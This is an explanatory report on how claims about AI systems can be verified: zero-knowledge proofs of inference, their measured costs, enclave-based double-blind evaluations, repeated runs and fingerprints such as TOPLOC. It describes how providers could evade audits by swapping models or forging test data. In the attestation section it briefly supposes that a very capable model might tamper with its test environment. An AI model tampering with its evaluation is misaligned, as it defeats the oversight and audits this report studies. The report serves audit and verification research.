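| System | What it proves | Model | Reported proving time | Hardware |
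|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Up to 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for the largest model, or about 0.39 seconds per token | One A100 with 40 GB of memory |
| zkGPT | One pass over a short text, apparently 32 tokens | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | 21.8 seconds, or about 0.68 seconds per token | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (270 million) | 0.34–0.47 and 0.69–0.94 seconds per token | Servers without a GPU |
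| zkAgent | A whole generated text | GPT-2, 512 tokens | About 0.30 seconds per generated token | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Inference | Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.019 seconds per token (53 tokens per second) | One H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA training step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step | One A100 with 80 GB of memory |
| zkLLMPoT | The covered operations in one audit pass over 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the largest model | One A100 with 40 GB of memory |

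These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the systems, because the hardware, text lengths, rounding and security levels all differ. They also measure different tasks. zkLLM proves one pass over an existing text. A model that writes a text makes a new pass for each token, so proving each pass separately would repeat much of the same work. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid this by proving the whole text at once, but their figures come from models far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

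Checking a proof is much cheaper. A zkLLM proof is under 200 kilobytes, and DeepProve's verifier takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

#### Independent measurements

Xia and colleagues ran several of the systems themselves. DeepProve ran at 57.1 tokens per minute, close to the published 64 for the same setting on a different server. zkLLM was slower than its published figure. One layer of a model with 7 billion parameters took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, so a full pass through all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes. That is nearly twice the 803 seconds that the zkLLM paper reports for a model almost twice as large. This isn't a strict replication, because Xia and colleagues used a revised public version of the code and a different type of A100.

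They also found that that code doesn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so someone could alter the weights and the proof would still pass. The published method includes a commitment to the weights, but a buyer who tested only whether honest proofs pass would never notice that the software leaves it out.

VeriLoRA's training steps also took longer in these tests. With 2,048 tokens, a step took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, that was about 11,000 times as long as the same step without a proof. The VeriLoRA paper reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times. Checking the proof also took longer, at 40 to 47 seconds per step.

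#### The claim of 53 tokens per second

Attestable's figure is roughly 20 times faster per token than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice as large. Attestable is an Israeli start-up whose founding team includes former employees of the blockchain company StarkWare, according to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv*. When it launched in August 2026, the company claimed to have solved a problem that others considered impossible.

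noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary that quotes the company's technical post at length, lists the conditions behind the number. Attestable calls its results "alpha" and measured the 53 tokens per second on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest that its system supports. Gemma 4 itself can handle 256,000. The system also rounds the matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. The company reports proofs of 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes and checking times of 157 to 648 milliseconds.

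Attestable's post gives neither the total time to produce a proof nor the memory required. If 53 tokens per second is the overall proving rate, the 16,000-token sequence took about five minutes. The post also doesn't name the proof system or include an analysis of its soundness, and as of 12 August nobody outside the company could rerun the test with public software. Outsiders can't yet check whether a cheating prover could forge a proof, and a fast proof is of little use if it can be forged. The result may well be real, since an H100 is faster than an A100 and small whole numbers suit the hardware better than the large ones in older proof systems.

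### Where the time goes

Part of the overhead comes from a mismatch between proof systems and AI hardware. AI chips are very fast at multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proof systems based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication takes many smaller operations. Newer systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, which take fewer. Until very recently, proof systems did not use a GPU's tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI.

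The amount of data is another cause. A model running normally can discard most intermediate values within moments, but a prover has to account for all of them. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time. DeepProve needed 60 gigabytes of ordinary memory to prove a 64-token text with a 270-million-parameter model, and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens.

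The prover then has to commit to much of this data and prove facts about the commitments. In one test that Xia and colleagues cite, a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove a single fact about them.

Wang's measurements for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, show how much time and storage these proofs can require for a large model. Converting the model to whole numbers expanded it from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. Wang then timed separate components. The proof of just one of the model's many matrix multiplications took 204,138 seconds, nearly 57 hours, on a high-end workstation, with software that didn't use the GPU. About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights, which Wang says later requests can reuse.

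No single improvement is likely to remove most of the proving time, because the slowest part changes with the system and the length of the text. With VeriLoRA, proving facts about the fixed weights took roughly 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Over the same range, the equivalent work for intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Speeding up one part can also leave the others as the main delay. A GPU design called Chimera made sumcheck almost eight times faster, but the full proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. Xia and colleagues tried four engineering changes to zkLLM, and the proving time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

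Special chips could speed up these proofs, but there is little evidence yet about how much. Of the 20 accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on neural networks, and none on language models.

### A million-token agent run

An AI agent that works on a task for hours can easily process a million tokens. At zkLLM's 0.39 seconds per token, proving such a run would take about four and a half days on one A100. At Attestable's 0.019 seconds per token, it would take a little over five hours on one H100. If the slower speed that Xia and colleagues measured for zkLLM on a smaller model is more realistic, the zkLLM proof would take more than eight and a half days.

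These estimates are rough. Neither system has proved a text anywhere near a million tokens long, which is almost 500 times the length of zkLLM's test and more than 60 times Attestable's limit. Both estimates also assume that the work per token stays constant. In a standard language model, though, each token can draw on all the earlier ones, so part of the work grows with the square of the length. Splitting the run into short pieces would avoid this growth only if the agent had worked in short pieces.

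The estimates also depend on which tokens are counted. An agent often rereads its instructions and earlier results at every step, so one that makes 50 calls to a model and reads 20,000 tokens each time has processed a million tokens, even if it wrote very few. A good proof system could reuse some of the repeated work instead of proving it all again. The estimates also leave out the agent's tools, such as a web browser or a database, which are separate programs that an inference proof for the model doesn't cover.

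A company could finish sooner by using more GPUs, if the proof splits well, but it would still have to pay for all the computation. This may be acceptable for a benchmark. A test with 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each would take about 54 hours to prove on one A100 at zkLLM's rate, and the developer would need to do this only once per version of the model.

### Proving only when someone asks

Proving every output of a popular service is much harder to justify, because it would take a lot of hardware and hardly anyone would look at most of the proofs. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would need, in addition to the machines that run the model, about 4,500 A100s running around the clock to generate the proofs at 0.39 seconds per token, or about 220 H100s at 0.019 seconds.

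Scaramuzza and colleagues argue that full zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense for audits on demand, where the company produces a proof only after someone asks about a specific output. Their framework, ZKMLOps, manages such audits and can work with different proof tools. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that a credit score came from the approved model. The bank commits to the model and to a set of approved inputs. When the auditor asks about a score, the bank generates a proof and sends it with the key needed to check it. The auditor can check the proof months later without the bank's help, and never sees the weights.

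ZKMLOps reports that, for a simple statistical model with 110 parameters running on an Apple workstation, producing a result took 4.7 millionths of a second and proving it took about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long. That overhead would be excessive if every credit score were proved as it is issued, but 0.6 seconds is negligible if a proof is generated only when a customer disputes a score.

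The same reasoning can apply to language models, although Scaramuzza and colleagues didn't test any. Proving their largest model, which had 3.5 million parameters, took about 7.8 seconds. At zkLLM's rate, proving a disputed exchange of 2,000 tokens would take about 13 minutes of GPU time. A regulator or court could wait that long, but it is too slow for use during a live chat.

ZKMLOps can also prove only a random sample of outputs, one of several approaches that need less computation but give less certainty. In a table by Scaramuzza and colleagues, proving one output in 1,000 cuts the average time from 594 to 1.49 milliseconds, a factor of about 400 rather than the four orders of magnitude they claim. Even the smaller figure is unreliable, because each run had only 300 inputs and would often have contained no proved output. Their results for one output in ten are more reliable and show the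 expected tenfold reduction.

#### What the company has to record in advance

On-demand proofs work only if the company commits to the input, the output and the model version at the time of each output. Otherwise, it could wait for a complaint and then look for a model that makes the disputed answer appear legitimate. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the company also has to commit to the random numbers.

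These records are small for a chatbot's answer but can be huge for training. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a random selection of them in secure hardware. The commitments made training 11 to 36% slower, and for a 14-billion-parameter model the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Replacing the secure hardware with zero-knowledge proofs is an open research problem.

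Rounding can also cause problems. Companies normally run their models with floating-point numbers, which allow fractions, while most proof systems use whole numbers, so the two calculations can give slightly different results. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too. An honest company might therefore be unable to prove an answer it really gave. The cleanest solution is to run the model for users with the same arithmetic as the proof, but researchers don't yet know how well this preserves the quality of large models.

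The company also needs the original input to produce a proof. If it stores every conversation in case of a dispute, it recreates the kind of archive that hackers can steal and courts can demand. It could instead keep only the commitment and give the user a copy of the conversation, along with the secret random number that opens the commitment. The user would hand these back only to challenge an answer. The company would have much less to leak, but if the user lost the copy, nobody could prove what the model had said.

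## Which claims about an AI system can such a proof not settle?

Even if zero-knowledge proofs became fast and needed little computing power, a valid one could still mislead. It proves a mathematical statement, which may differ from what the law requires or the public cares about. The data behind it may be fake or unrepresentative, and the model may not be the one customers use. Some checks also need a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, which a company can't replace with a computation.

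### Duties that fit a formula and duties that don't

A bank that wants to prove its lending model is fair first has to choose a formula for fairness. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 600 of 1,000 in group B. A model that approves exactly the people who would repay makes no mistakes about either group, but its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. A model that approves 700 people in each group has equal approval rates, but it rejects at least 100 people in group A who would repay and approves at least 100 in group B who wouldn't. The bank could prove these facts about either model, and people could still disagree about which one is fair.

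In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried to translate a whole set of duties into provable statements. They started from SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The table lists their eight supervisory duties and a data-quality requirement they added.

| Duty | Evidence the bank could produce | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
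| Conceptual soundness | A proof comparing the model's performance with an approved benchmark | Whether the design and assumptions make sense |
| Outcomes analysis | A proof that predictions match real outcomes within a set tolerance | Whether the tolerance is right |
| Sensitivity testing | A proof that small input changes have limited effects on sampled cases | How the model handles other cases |
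| Fair lending | A proof that a gap between groups is below a threshold | Whether the measure and threshold are right |
| Monitoring for drift | A proof that recent data resemble the validation data | Whether a change in the data matters |
| Independent validation | A signature from a reviewer with a separate key | Whether the reviewer did a serious review |
| Documentation | A hash linking the versions of the model, data and controls | Whether the documents explain the model well |
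| Effective challenge | A record that the bank withdrew an attestation when a threshold required it | Whether experts could and did object |
| Data quality | A proof that the data follow approved cleaning rules | Whether those rules distort the result |

Uddin and colleagues built the fair-lending and outcomes proofs and applied the cleaning rules, but most of the table has only been designed. They tested their work on public US mortgage data from 2022, using a simple model based on the applicant's income, the loan amount, and the loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios. Their 32 proofs, covering 32,768 applications, showed that the model's approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants differed by 6.24 percentage points. With the same proofs, the model would fail if the supervisor allowed a gap of 5 points and pass if it allowed 10.

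A formula can also be a poor measure of the property it's named after. The outcomes proof reported a calibration error of 0.334, which is surprisingly high for this type of model. The formula compares the share of correct decisions with the average predicted probability. If the predicted probability is the probability of approval, accurate predictions can produce a large error. Suppose the model gives a group of applicants a 10% chance of approval, rejects them all, and is right about 90% of them. The formula would record an error of 80 percentage points. The description could be read another way, but the proof would be valid under either reading.

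Uddin and colleagues count conceptual soundness among the duties that cryptography can enforce. The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers more. It accepts comparison with other models as one useful assessment, but also describes validators examining the model's assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' qualitative judgements. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and influence to bring about changes. A signature can prove that someone with the right key approved a model, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove that person was competent or examined the model closely. They leave that question to bank examiners.

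The guidance and the law can also change while the proof stays the same. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, about four months before *ZK-SR117* appeared. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rescinded its parallel guidance the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI.

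The legal meaning of a gap in approval rates has also changed. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule in April under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise this kind of liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged, so a gap in mortgage approvals may still matter legally. A court challenge to the rule is also under way, and Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site, reports that written arguments won't finish until January 2027.

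A public authority can reduce the problem by choosing the formula and threshold before the company runs the test. Named experts can sign for the judgements that no formula covers, which at least creates a lasting record of who approved what. The public then has to trust the authority to choose well and the experts to be diligent. Scaramuzza and colleagues also limit the role of their proofs, treating them as evidence about computations that auditors then weigh against the law.

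### Whether the data are real and representative

A commitment fixes data, but it doesn't show where the data came from. A bank could invent 30,000 applicants whom its model treats equally, commit to their records and produce a valid proof that the gap between groups is small. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out this weakness in three systems for proving fairness. One of them, OATH, is vulnerable when the company under audit chooses the test data.

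Real records can mislead too. Uddin and colleagues tested their mortgage model on 102,477 applications that they had kept out of its training, and found a gap in approval rates of 9.1 percentage points. After they limited extreme values in the data, the gap was 6.5 points. They attribute the difference to a single application whose loan-to-value ratio, apparently a placeholder code, was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average. But one row among 102,477 can't move approval rates that far, so similar codes in the training data probably distorted the model as well. A bank could have produced a valid proof from either version of the data.

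Sample size also matters. In simulations, Uddin and colleagues set the permitted gap at 5 points and the true gap at 7. The test flagged the model only 12.8% of the time with 1,024 applications, but 88.7% of the time with 32,768. A bank with a small sample could therefore honestly prove that its model passed, even though the model broke the limit across all applicants.

To stop a bank from picking favourable applications, Uddin and colleagues have the examiner issue a random number, which a fixed rule turns into a selection of rows. They note that the bank could still remove awkward cases from the pool before the number arrives, so they propose that it publish a commitment to the entire pool in advance, alongside the reports it must already file with regulators. The random number should come from a public source on a schedule fixed beforehand, so that a friendly examiner can't wait for a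 number that suits the bank.

The experiment didn't include these safeguards. It used a fixed piece of text in place of the random number. Even the full design would depend on the bank's filings, because an application the bank never recorded can't appear in the sample.

Other designs rely on an outside party. With *ZKPROV* (2025), a company that provides a language model can prove that a dataset carries a valid signature without revealing the dataset. The signer must still be trusted to have checked the data before signing. *FairZK* (2025) proves limits on a model's unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population. These statistics can come from public agencies or from a third party's confidential dataset. If the dataset is confidential, the company can't tune its model to it, and the third party has to prove that it calculated the statistics correctly. That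 proof doesn't show that the third party's records are genuine, so someone has to vouch for them.

### Whether customers get the model that passed

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of software that behaves differently during an audit. A lender could do something similar with two models. It could commit to a fair one and give a valid proof that its approval gap is small, but use the other to decide real applications.

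Uddin and colleagues tested part of this problem by training two versions of their mortgage model. A proof made with the first version failed verification with the second version's key. So a bank can't pass off an old proof as a new one if the examiner has the retrained model's key. But the test doesn't show which version rejected a particular applicant. Their software also lacks a separate commitment to the weights, so the examiner can confirm only that the weights built into a given key produced the reported gap.

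The solution is to bind each output to the committed model, using the same commitments that on-demand proofs need. The bank's customers or an auditor would have to request proofs often enough to deter cheating. The commitments should also cover the final decision, because if a loan officer or a separate rule can override the model's score, a proof of the score doesn't show why the bank rejected someone.

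In OATH, customers' queries leave commitments that an auditor can later check, in zero knowledge, for fairness, correctness and consistency with the certified model. This also helps with forged test data, because the auditor can use customers' real queries instead. The scheme assumes that the company, its customers and the auditor don't collude. A lender that controlled enough customer accounts could fill the record with convenient queries. Decisions made outside the scheme would leave no commitments to check.

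An auditor can also hide which cases it is checking. In an ordinary audit, the company sees each test case and can give it special treatment. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) has the auditor draw its sample from a larger pool of cases and collect the model's answers through private information retrieval, a method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor learns only the answers it retrieves. To pass reliably, the company needs answers that are fair across the whole pool. The result applies only to that pool, so the public has to trust that it resembles the people the model judges in practice.

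### Judgements and laboratory tests

Chiesa and colleagues study claims that nobody can check by computation alone. In one example, an AI system uses an employee's confidential medical records to conclude that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to know whether the conclusion is sound, but checking it requires a physician to assess the records. In another, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and a prospective business partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Testing those properties requires a laboratory, but anyone who gets a sample can work out the molecule's structure, which is a trade secret.

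In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of answers that a program can query without access to how the answers are produced. Here the physician and the laboratory are oracles, and the secret witness is the medical records or the molecule. The prover claims to have a witness that passes a public checking procedure, which may query the oracle.

Earlier research had shown that a verifier can't always check such claims much faster than by running the procedure itself. Chiesa and colleagues therefore dropped the demand for speed and proved that zero-knowledge verification isn't always possible even if the verifier can take longer than the procedure.

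#### The table of random bits

The counterexample replaces the laboratory with a table of random bits. If the secret is m bits long, the table has m columns and a row for each of the 2^m possible secrets. A secret is valid if its row contains only zeros. Each row could stand for a molecule and each column for a test, with a zero meaning the molecule passed.

This is an invented table for m = 3, next to a copy in which somebody has changed row 101 to zeros:

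| Row label | Original table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

Anyone can search eight rows. But if m is 200, there are more than 10^60 rows, each with a one in 2^200 chance of being all zeros, so searching for a valid row is hopeless. Someone who already knows the row's label can still check it by reading 200 bits.

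Suppose there were a reliable protocol for proving that the table has an all-zero row without revealing which one. A cheater could pick a label at random, say 101, and run the honest prover's program with it. Whenever the program queried row 101, the cheater would return zeros, as in the altered table. The verifier consults the original table, which has no all-zero row, so it should reject the claim.

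If the altered table were the real one, the exchange would be honest, row 101 would be valid, and the verifier should accept. The prover's program would still get the same answers and send the same messages. Since the tables differ only in row 101, a verifier that never reads that row can't tell the two cases apart, so it reaches the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

A reliable verifier therefore has to read row 101 in the honest exchange. To do that, it needs the label, which is the secret. Extra time helps only if the verifier can search the whole table.

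In the proof, a large random table has no all-zero row about 37% of the time, so the chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and revealing a valid secret must add up to at least about 0.36 and can't all be tiny. The theorem rules out even witness hiding, a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge under which the verifier may learn something about the secret but can't recover a valid one.

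#### Why a debate doesn't help

In a debate, one AI system argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Researchers have proposed debate for supervising AI systems on tasks that a judge couldn't check alone. Debate avoids the earlier limit on fast verification if at least one debater is honest, so it might seem to avoid this limit too.

But if both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only the system defending the claim knows it, we can treat the opponent and the judge as one verifier, which makes the debate an ordinary exchange between a prover and a verifier. The argument about row 101 then applies again, so a reliable debate would reveal the secret to the opponent and the judge together, even if both followed the rules.

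#### What the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem doesn't affect ordinary proofs about a fixed model. A company can prove that committed weights gave a certain answer, or scored 870 out of 1,000 on a fixed test, without querying an outside source. Chiesa and colleagues cite OATH and other existing systems as evidence that privacy and verification are compatible when an audit is an ordinary computation.

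The impossibility result shows only that no single method can privately do every check that involves a person or a laboratory. The counterexample uses independent random bits, whereas real tests have patterns. For example, similar molecules often behave similarly. Some practical checks may therefore have private proofs, but each would need its own method.

#### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues also found a general solution, in which the oracle signs its answers. When the prover queries the oracle, it receives an answer and a digital signature covering both the query and the answer. The verifier can then confirm that the answer is genuine without repeating the query.

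The full list of questions, answers and signatures from the checking procedure would convince the verifier, but the questions might contain the medical records or the molecule's structure. So the prover keeps the list secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a witness and a list of signed answers with which the procedure accepts. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so the impossibility result no longer applies. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature. The method works for every checking procedure of this kind, and verification is fast. It needs no honest opponent, and its only cryptographic assumption is a secure hash function. Chiesa and colleagues kept the construction simple to show that it's feasible, and suggest that newer proof systems would make it efficient.

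Signed answers require trust in the signer, who sees every question and must keep it private, protect the signing key and sign only genuine answers. A signature doesn't make a careless medical opinion correct. A laboratory must also make sure the sample it tests is the molecule named in the question.

The drawbacks of this trust depend on the case. An occupational physician would normally see the employee's records anyway, so having the physician sign the judgement exposes little more information. The drug company has to reveal its molecule to the laboratory, and its partner has to trust the laboratory not to sign favourable results for a paying client.

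## Can trusted hardware, repeated runs or random checks give evidence more cheaply?

Trusted hardware, repeated runs and random checks can all take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but each requires trust in someone. Trusted hardware requires trust mainly in the chip maker, repeated runs in at least one of several providers, and random checks in whoever does the checking.

### Attestation step by step

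A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner during computation. An auditor could send secret test questions into an enclave and the developer could send the model's weights, without either seeing what the other had sent. But both first need to know what software is running in the enclave. They can learn this from an attestation, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

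The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The maker publishes certificates showing that the matching public keys belong to genuine chips. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the first layer of software, that layer hashes the next one before starting it, and so on up to the application. The chip signs a report containing these hashes (called measurements), a public key that the enclave has just generated, and a one-time number from the auditor, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.

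The auditor checks the signature, the certificate and the one-time number, then compares the measurements with the expected ones. A measurement is a string of characters, so the auditor has to know which software produces it. If the source code is public and compiling it always gives an identical file, anyone can compile it and calculate the measurement. The auditor sends the questions, encrypted with the enclave's public key, only if everything matches. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

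An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that copies the questions to the developer would still have a genuine measurement, so someone still has to read the code. The measurements also describe the software only as it loads. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model tampered with its test environment, the measurements would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That would require measuring the software again while it runs, which isn't part of the process they describe.

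### A public log of approved software

An auditor can study one enclave for weeks, but a chatbot's users need their devices to compare its measurements with a list of approved software automatically. If the operator keeps that list private, it could add a version of the software that copies conversations and send the altered list to a single target, such as a journalist.

A public log makes this much harder. The operator can add new versions, but everyone sees the same list and can detect a later change or deletion. Devices send data only to software on the list. The operator could still approve a malicious version, but would have to publish its measurement first. Researchers could then ask for the source code and check whether it produces that measurement.

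According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing service runs a language model in an enclave under a policy that outsiders can check. The policy lists the approved versions of the model, its system prompt (standing instructions) and the software that runs it. Including the system prompt is useful because an operator can change a chatbot's behaviour a lot by editing the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

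A log can also connect a test result to the model that customers use. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a new enclave starts for each customer session, checks that it has loaded the model whose audit result is in the log, and stops if it hasn't. Each answer comes with a signature that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A lender could not pass an audit with one model and use a different one for its customers without breaking this link. Schnabl and colleagues also publish the enclave's software and build scripts so anyone can reconstruct the test environment. They compare this to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests from its devices.

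### Audits that have used enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In the enclave, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts from ToxicChat. Outside the enclave, the same rounded model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in two set-ups, so the enclave made no obvious difference. A version with 16-bit weights on a GPU scored 58.9%. The attested score was therefore genuine, but it probably understated what the full model could do.

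Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times actually compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.) Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, which Nitro enclaves couldn't use.

Nvidia's H100 has an enclave mode. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret tests. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call, but moving the data, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.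 The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it this way, though neither put anything secret at risk.

Google did so in 2026. The non-profit auditor AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller private models, in an enclave with a single H100. AVERI used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

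Neither *Double Blind Evals* nor Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), gives the model's score, so the public has learned that such an audit is possible but not how safe the model is. *Double Blind Evals* puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia post rather than a measurement from the audit. The larger burden was people's time, mostly for legal agreements and code review.

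### Trust in the chip maker and the building

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer to protect the secrets in the chips and the keys behind the certificates. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues say this risk is limited because the closed layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't give one victim a special version, and because a verifier can reject outdated versions. They think the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protections.

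According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the auditors' prompts or the model's responses. But believing this takes more trust in Google than the method ideally requires, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys.

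The auditors also couldn't inspect all of the model's code. The method normally lets a developer hide part of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden part calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition was too much work for the project. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

The enclave still improved on the usual way of testing a private model, in which the developer receives the questions in plain text. It made the questions much less likely to end up in training data by accident. The enclave provides weaker evidence for someone who suspects Google of cheating deliberately.

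Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves from major manufacturers. The manufacturers have responded with security updates or treated attacks that need physical access as outside what their products promise. An auditor who distrusts a developer should therefore be reluctant to use a machine in the developer's building. The 2024 pilot's design allows a third party to host the enclave instead.

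The parties could also repeat an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that a reader who trusts any one of the manufacturers could then believe the result. But the weights and test questions would be less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

### Running the same request several times

A customer can also send a request to several providers and compare the answers. If they all agree and at least one provider is honest, the answer is right. If they disagree, a referee has to find out who is wrong, preferably without redoing the whole computation.

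Suppose two providers disagree about a computation with 1,024 steps, and each has committed to its intermediate results. A referee compares their results at the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. Ten rounds of halving leave a single step, which the referee recomputes.

This method needs at least one extra run, which takes far less computation than today's zero-knowledge proofs. Xia and colleagues note that it works even if only one provider is honest. But someone who sees the answer later has to trust that the providers didn't all collude. Every provider also needs the prompt and the model's weights, so the method suits open models much better than private ones.

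Honest providers may disagree too, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large model produced 80 different texts, even though the model always chose its most likely next token.

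Special software can make repeated runs identical if the hardware and settings are the same. Commercial providers use many kinds of hardware and settings, so a verifier usually needs a test that allows small differences.

### Fingerprints of a model's work

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for companies that host open models. A host might secretly use a smaller model, round the weights more coarsely or add its own instructions to the prompt. With TOPLOC, the host records the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, so each fingerprint takes up only 258 bytes.

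The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The verifier checks the exponent of each of the 128 values, which is the part of a stored number that sets its scale. The check fails if more than 38 exponents don't match. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125.

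In these tests, TOPLOC rejected no honest runs and accepted no altered ones. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that TOPLOC detected only 82.59% of violations in other tests, while the new method detected 96.02%. The comparison comes from the rival's developers, but it shows how much an error rate depends on the kinds of cheating tested. Ong and colleagues themselves expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect.

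A fingerprint also doesn't show how the host produced the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and submit a perfect fingerprint.

#### Predicting the next word

An alternative, Token-DiFR, checks the output tokens themselves. A language model chooses its tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can predict nearly every token. In experiments, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly.

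When the tokens differ, a larger gap between their scores is harder to explain by rounding. Suppose the verifier's model gives "Paris" a score of 9.2 and "Lyon" 9.1 after adding the shared random numbers. If the host returned "Lyon", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.1. If it returned "Rome", which scored 4.0, the gap of 5.2 suggests a different model or setting. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest runs.

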